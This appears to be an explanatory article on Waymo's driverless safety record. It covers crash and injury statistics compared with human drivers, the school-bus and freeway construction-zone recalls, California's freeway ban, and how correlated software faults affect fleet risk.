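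The mix of crash types doesn't show how often cars crash, but it can be used to check claims about which types have become rarer. Jang's results agree with Waymo's on intersections and single-vehicle crashes. The language model sorted only 74% of crashes correctly overall, though its errors understated the single-vehicle result. Its sorting also tended to follow the companies' account of events. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the driverless car hit the other vehicle, but the model sorted only seven of them that way. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end result.

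The same study examined a common objection to Waymo's injury figures, that an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Just over half of the driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Someone was injured in 66% of the human crashes Jang compared and 28% of the driverless ones, but in 44% of the driverless ones with a passenger on board. Empty vehicles account for about 42% of this apparent difference in severity. That share doesn't apply to Waymo's reduction in injury crashes per mile, most of which could come from having fewer crashes. Waymo answers that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not a seat is occupied. The equal reduction in airbag crashes supports this answer.

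### What the figures cannot yet settle

Waymo does not report deaths separately because its fleet has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers, which is the easiest of their tests. Waymo's fleet has driven 271.3 million miles, so even a record without a death would fall just short. At the national rate they used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. The serious-injury category includes deaths, which is encouraging, but 3 crashes are too few to show whether deaths and serious injuries have fallen equally.

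Some smaller categories are uncertain too. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13 for human drivers, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 68% lower to 31% higher than theirs. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which it reports as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and an equally safe fleet would have about a 15% chance of having none. In Austin, IIHS found Waymo's crash rate 4% higher than the human rate, but Collision Repair Mag gives the distance as only about 555,000 miles, so one crash more or less would change the result greatly.

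Waymo's crash rate cannot be fairly compared with another company's. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains that US operators must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes to be reportable or possibly so, compared with 18% to 19% for other companies. Cruise may have had worse crashes, or it may have had or reported fewer trivial ones. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can calculate how often its serious or trivial crashes happened.

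Raw crash counts can also make a fleet look less safe than it is. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) notes that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes reported in California by 19 November 2026. If Waymo's cars also drove 94% of the driverless miles, their crash rate would be average for driverless cars. Many of these crashes may also have been minor. In 41% of the collisions with other vehicles or objects that Waymo reported to the federal government, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

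### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. The bus signals this with flashing red lights and an arm that swings out from its side. On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo cars that had failed to stop. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason for the investigation. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. The recall filing with NHTSA covers 3,067 vehicles and describes a fault in which the car stopped or slowed correctly but then drove on too early.

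The filing traces this to an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. This feature had caused no known problems until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended. After the change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car off to let the bus proceed. Engineers testing the priority feature before that release would have had no reason to find the fault, because the change that exposed it was in another component.

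Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October. The company began installing a correction on 5 November and had updated every affected car by 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 citations for this fault, though they had hit nobody. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts.

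NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of another incident, in Austin on 12 January 2026. An unoccupied Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and no crash occurred.

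Here the car had stopped and asked for help, as a cautious design should, and the person got it wrong. The November correction concerned how the software ranked two priorities, so it could not have prevented a mistaken answer. The incident also shows why a car should not always treat an assistant's reply as certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car is 95% sure the signals are on. Assistants wrongly answer "No" 2% of the time when the signals are on, and rightly answer "No" 99% of the time when they are off. By the rule that the Bayes filter uses for sensor readings, the probability that the signals are on after a "No" is

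(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 28%

When children may be crossing, a 28% chance is a good reason to keep waiting or to ask a second person. The NTSB has not explained how Waymo's software weighs such answers, and its investigation is still open.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles, and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, one of them while a student was crossing the street, and Atlanta's public schools had recorded six. The query is meant partly to establish what caused the later incidents, and opening it is not a finding that the fix failed, since some incidents may have had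 causes other than the one Waymo corrected.

Waymo told Reuters that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. This is compatible with NHTSA's statement if most of the later incidents happened during the winter. The lack of citations is meaningful evidence of improvement, because the 12 citations in the recall filing came within about seven weeks, and at that rate the roughly 20 weeks of school between April and early November would have produced more than 30. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation and someone to pursue it, so citations can fall without an equal fall in violations. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a Waymo car moved off too early, alongside the same figure for human drivers.

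### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Waymo's amended recall filing with NHTSA, dated 2 July 2026, lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

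According to the filing, the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Better detection would help a car that misses a line of cones, but not one that recognises the cones and crosses them to avoid, say, a slow lorry. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in San Francisco in May, who described signs, lights and police in the distance and said his car sped up. His account would fit either explanation.

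The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software improves recognition, changes the priorities and slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which is useful because the car can slow down without being certain. Waymo also introduced measures to keep cars away from planned construction and to give remote assistants more ways to help. It began updating the software on 16 June, began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished the updates by 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July.

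On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. Correcting how the cars respond to cones and closure signs in construction zones would not necessarily help them interpret a moving roadblock like the one on Interstate 280.

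California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite the earlier corrections. The department will lift the ban only after Waymo shows it has dealt with the problem. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides in its other markets on the same day, but continued tests with a specialist behind the wheel. The company said the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. The ban was still in force when Land Line reported on it around 20 November.

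A period without a recorded incursion after a fix was weak evidence that the fix had worked. About 19 weeks passed between the first cars' return to the freeways and the incursion on 5 November. But cars with the original fault had also gone about five months from the opening of the freeway service to the earliest incursion in the recall filing. To judge the fix, Waymo would have needed to know how many construction zones the updated cars had met and how they had behaved in each.

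### How both records can be true

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still fail repeatedly, partly because not every failure causes a crash. Nobody has reported a collision in the school-bus and construction-zone incidents described here, so they don't add to the crash counts. Driving past a school bus is dangerous because a child might step out, but usually none does. The comparison also excludes the freeway incidents, because Waymo and IIHS both limited it to other roads.

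Even failures that cause crashes may barely change the average crash rate if they occur only in rare conditions. Suppose Waymo's cars met a certain situation once every 10 million miles and injured someone every time. This would add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's present rate of 0.67. The reduction compared with the human rate of 3.77 would fall only from 82% to about 80%. Over 271 million miles, about 27 people would have been hurt in that situation.

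Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway-safety officials, argues in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video. His argument is sound for the overall crash rate, which one video hardly changes. It applies less well to a fault that recurs under the same conditions after a correction, because each new case is direct evidence about those conditions. California's response reflects this distinction, since it banned the cars from freeways but let them keep operating on city streets.

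The larger the fleet, the sooner rare faults appear. At half a million trips a week, Waymo's cars encounter a condition that occurs once in a million trips about every two weeks. A person making two trips a day would take nearly 1,400 years to make a million trips. Human drivers collectively encounter the same rare conditions, but they don't share software, so their mistakes are less likely to coincide.

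Suppose 100 vehicles reach a badly marked lane closure, and each has a 5% chance of driving into it. If they act independently, five enter on average, and more than ten do so only about 1% of the time. If all 100 run the same software and receive the same view, there is a 95% chance that none enters and a 5% chance that all of them do. The average is five in both cases, but only the second carries a realistic risk of cars filling the construction site.

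Real fleets fall somewhere in between, because cars arrive at different moments and see different traffic. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent vehicles and 1 for identical behaviour. The variation in the number of failures among n cars is then the same, in proportion to the average, as it would be among

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent drivers. With 100 cars and a correlation of only 0.2, the result is about five. Human drivers are not fully independent either. In Austin, for instance, several passed the same school bus, and one of them was following the Waymo car.

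Construction-zone incursions have clustered in this way. Of the 16 with published dates, five happened on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 5 November, and only one happened on a day by itself. The flooded roads and the San Francisco power cut also affected several cars at once. Crashes may be closer to independent, since most depend on what a particular driver nearby does. But the usual confidence intervals for a crash rate, including Waymo's, are calculated as if every crash were independent, so they would be too narrow if a software fault caused crashes in groups.

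Corrections also spread quickly through shared software. Waymo installed its school-bus correction across the whole fleet in 12 days, faster than any campaign could change the habits of 3,000 human drivers. The August release had spread the original fault the same way. Waymo's published crash rate combines all its software versions, because each version alone has too few crashes to give a reliable rate. The published rate is therefore an average of past performance and may not match that of the latest version, which passengers now ride with.
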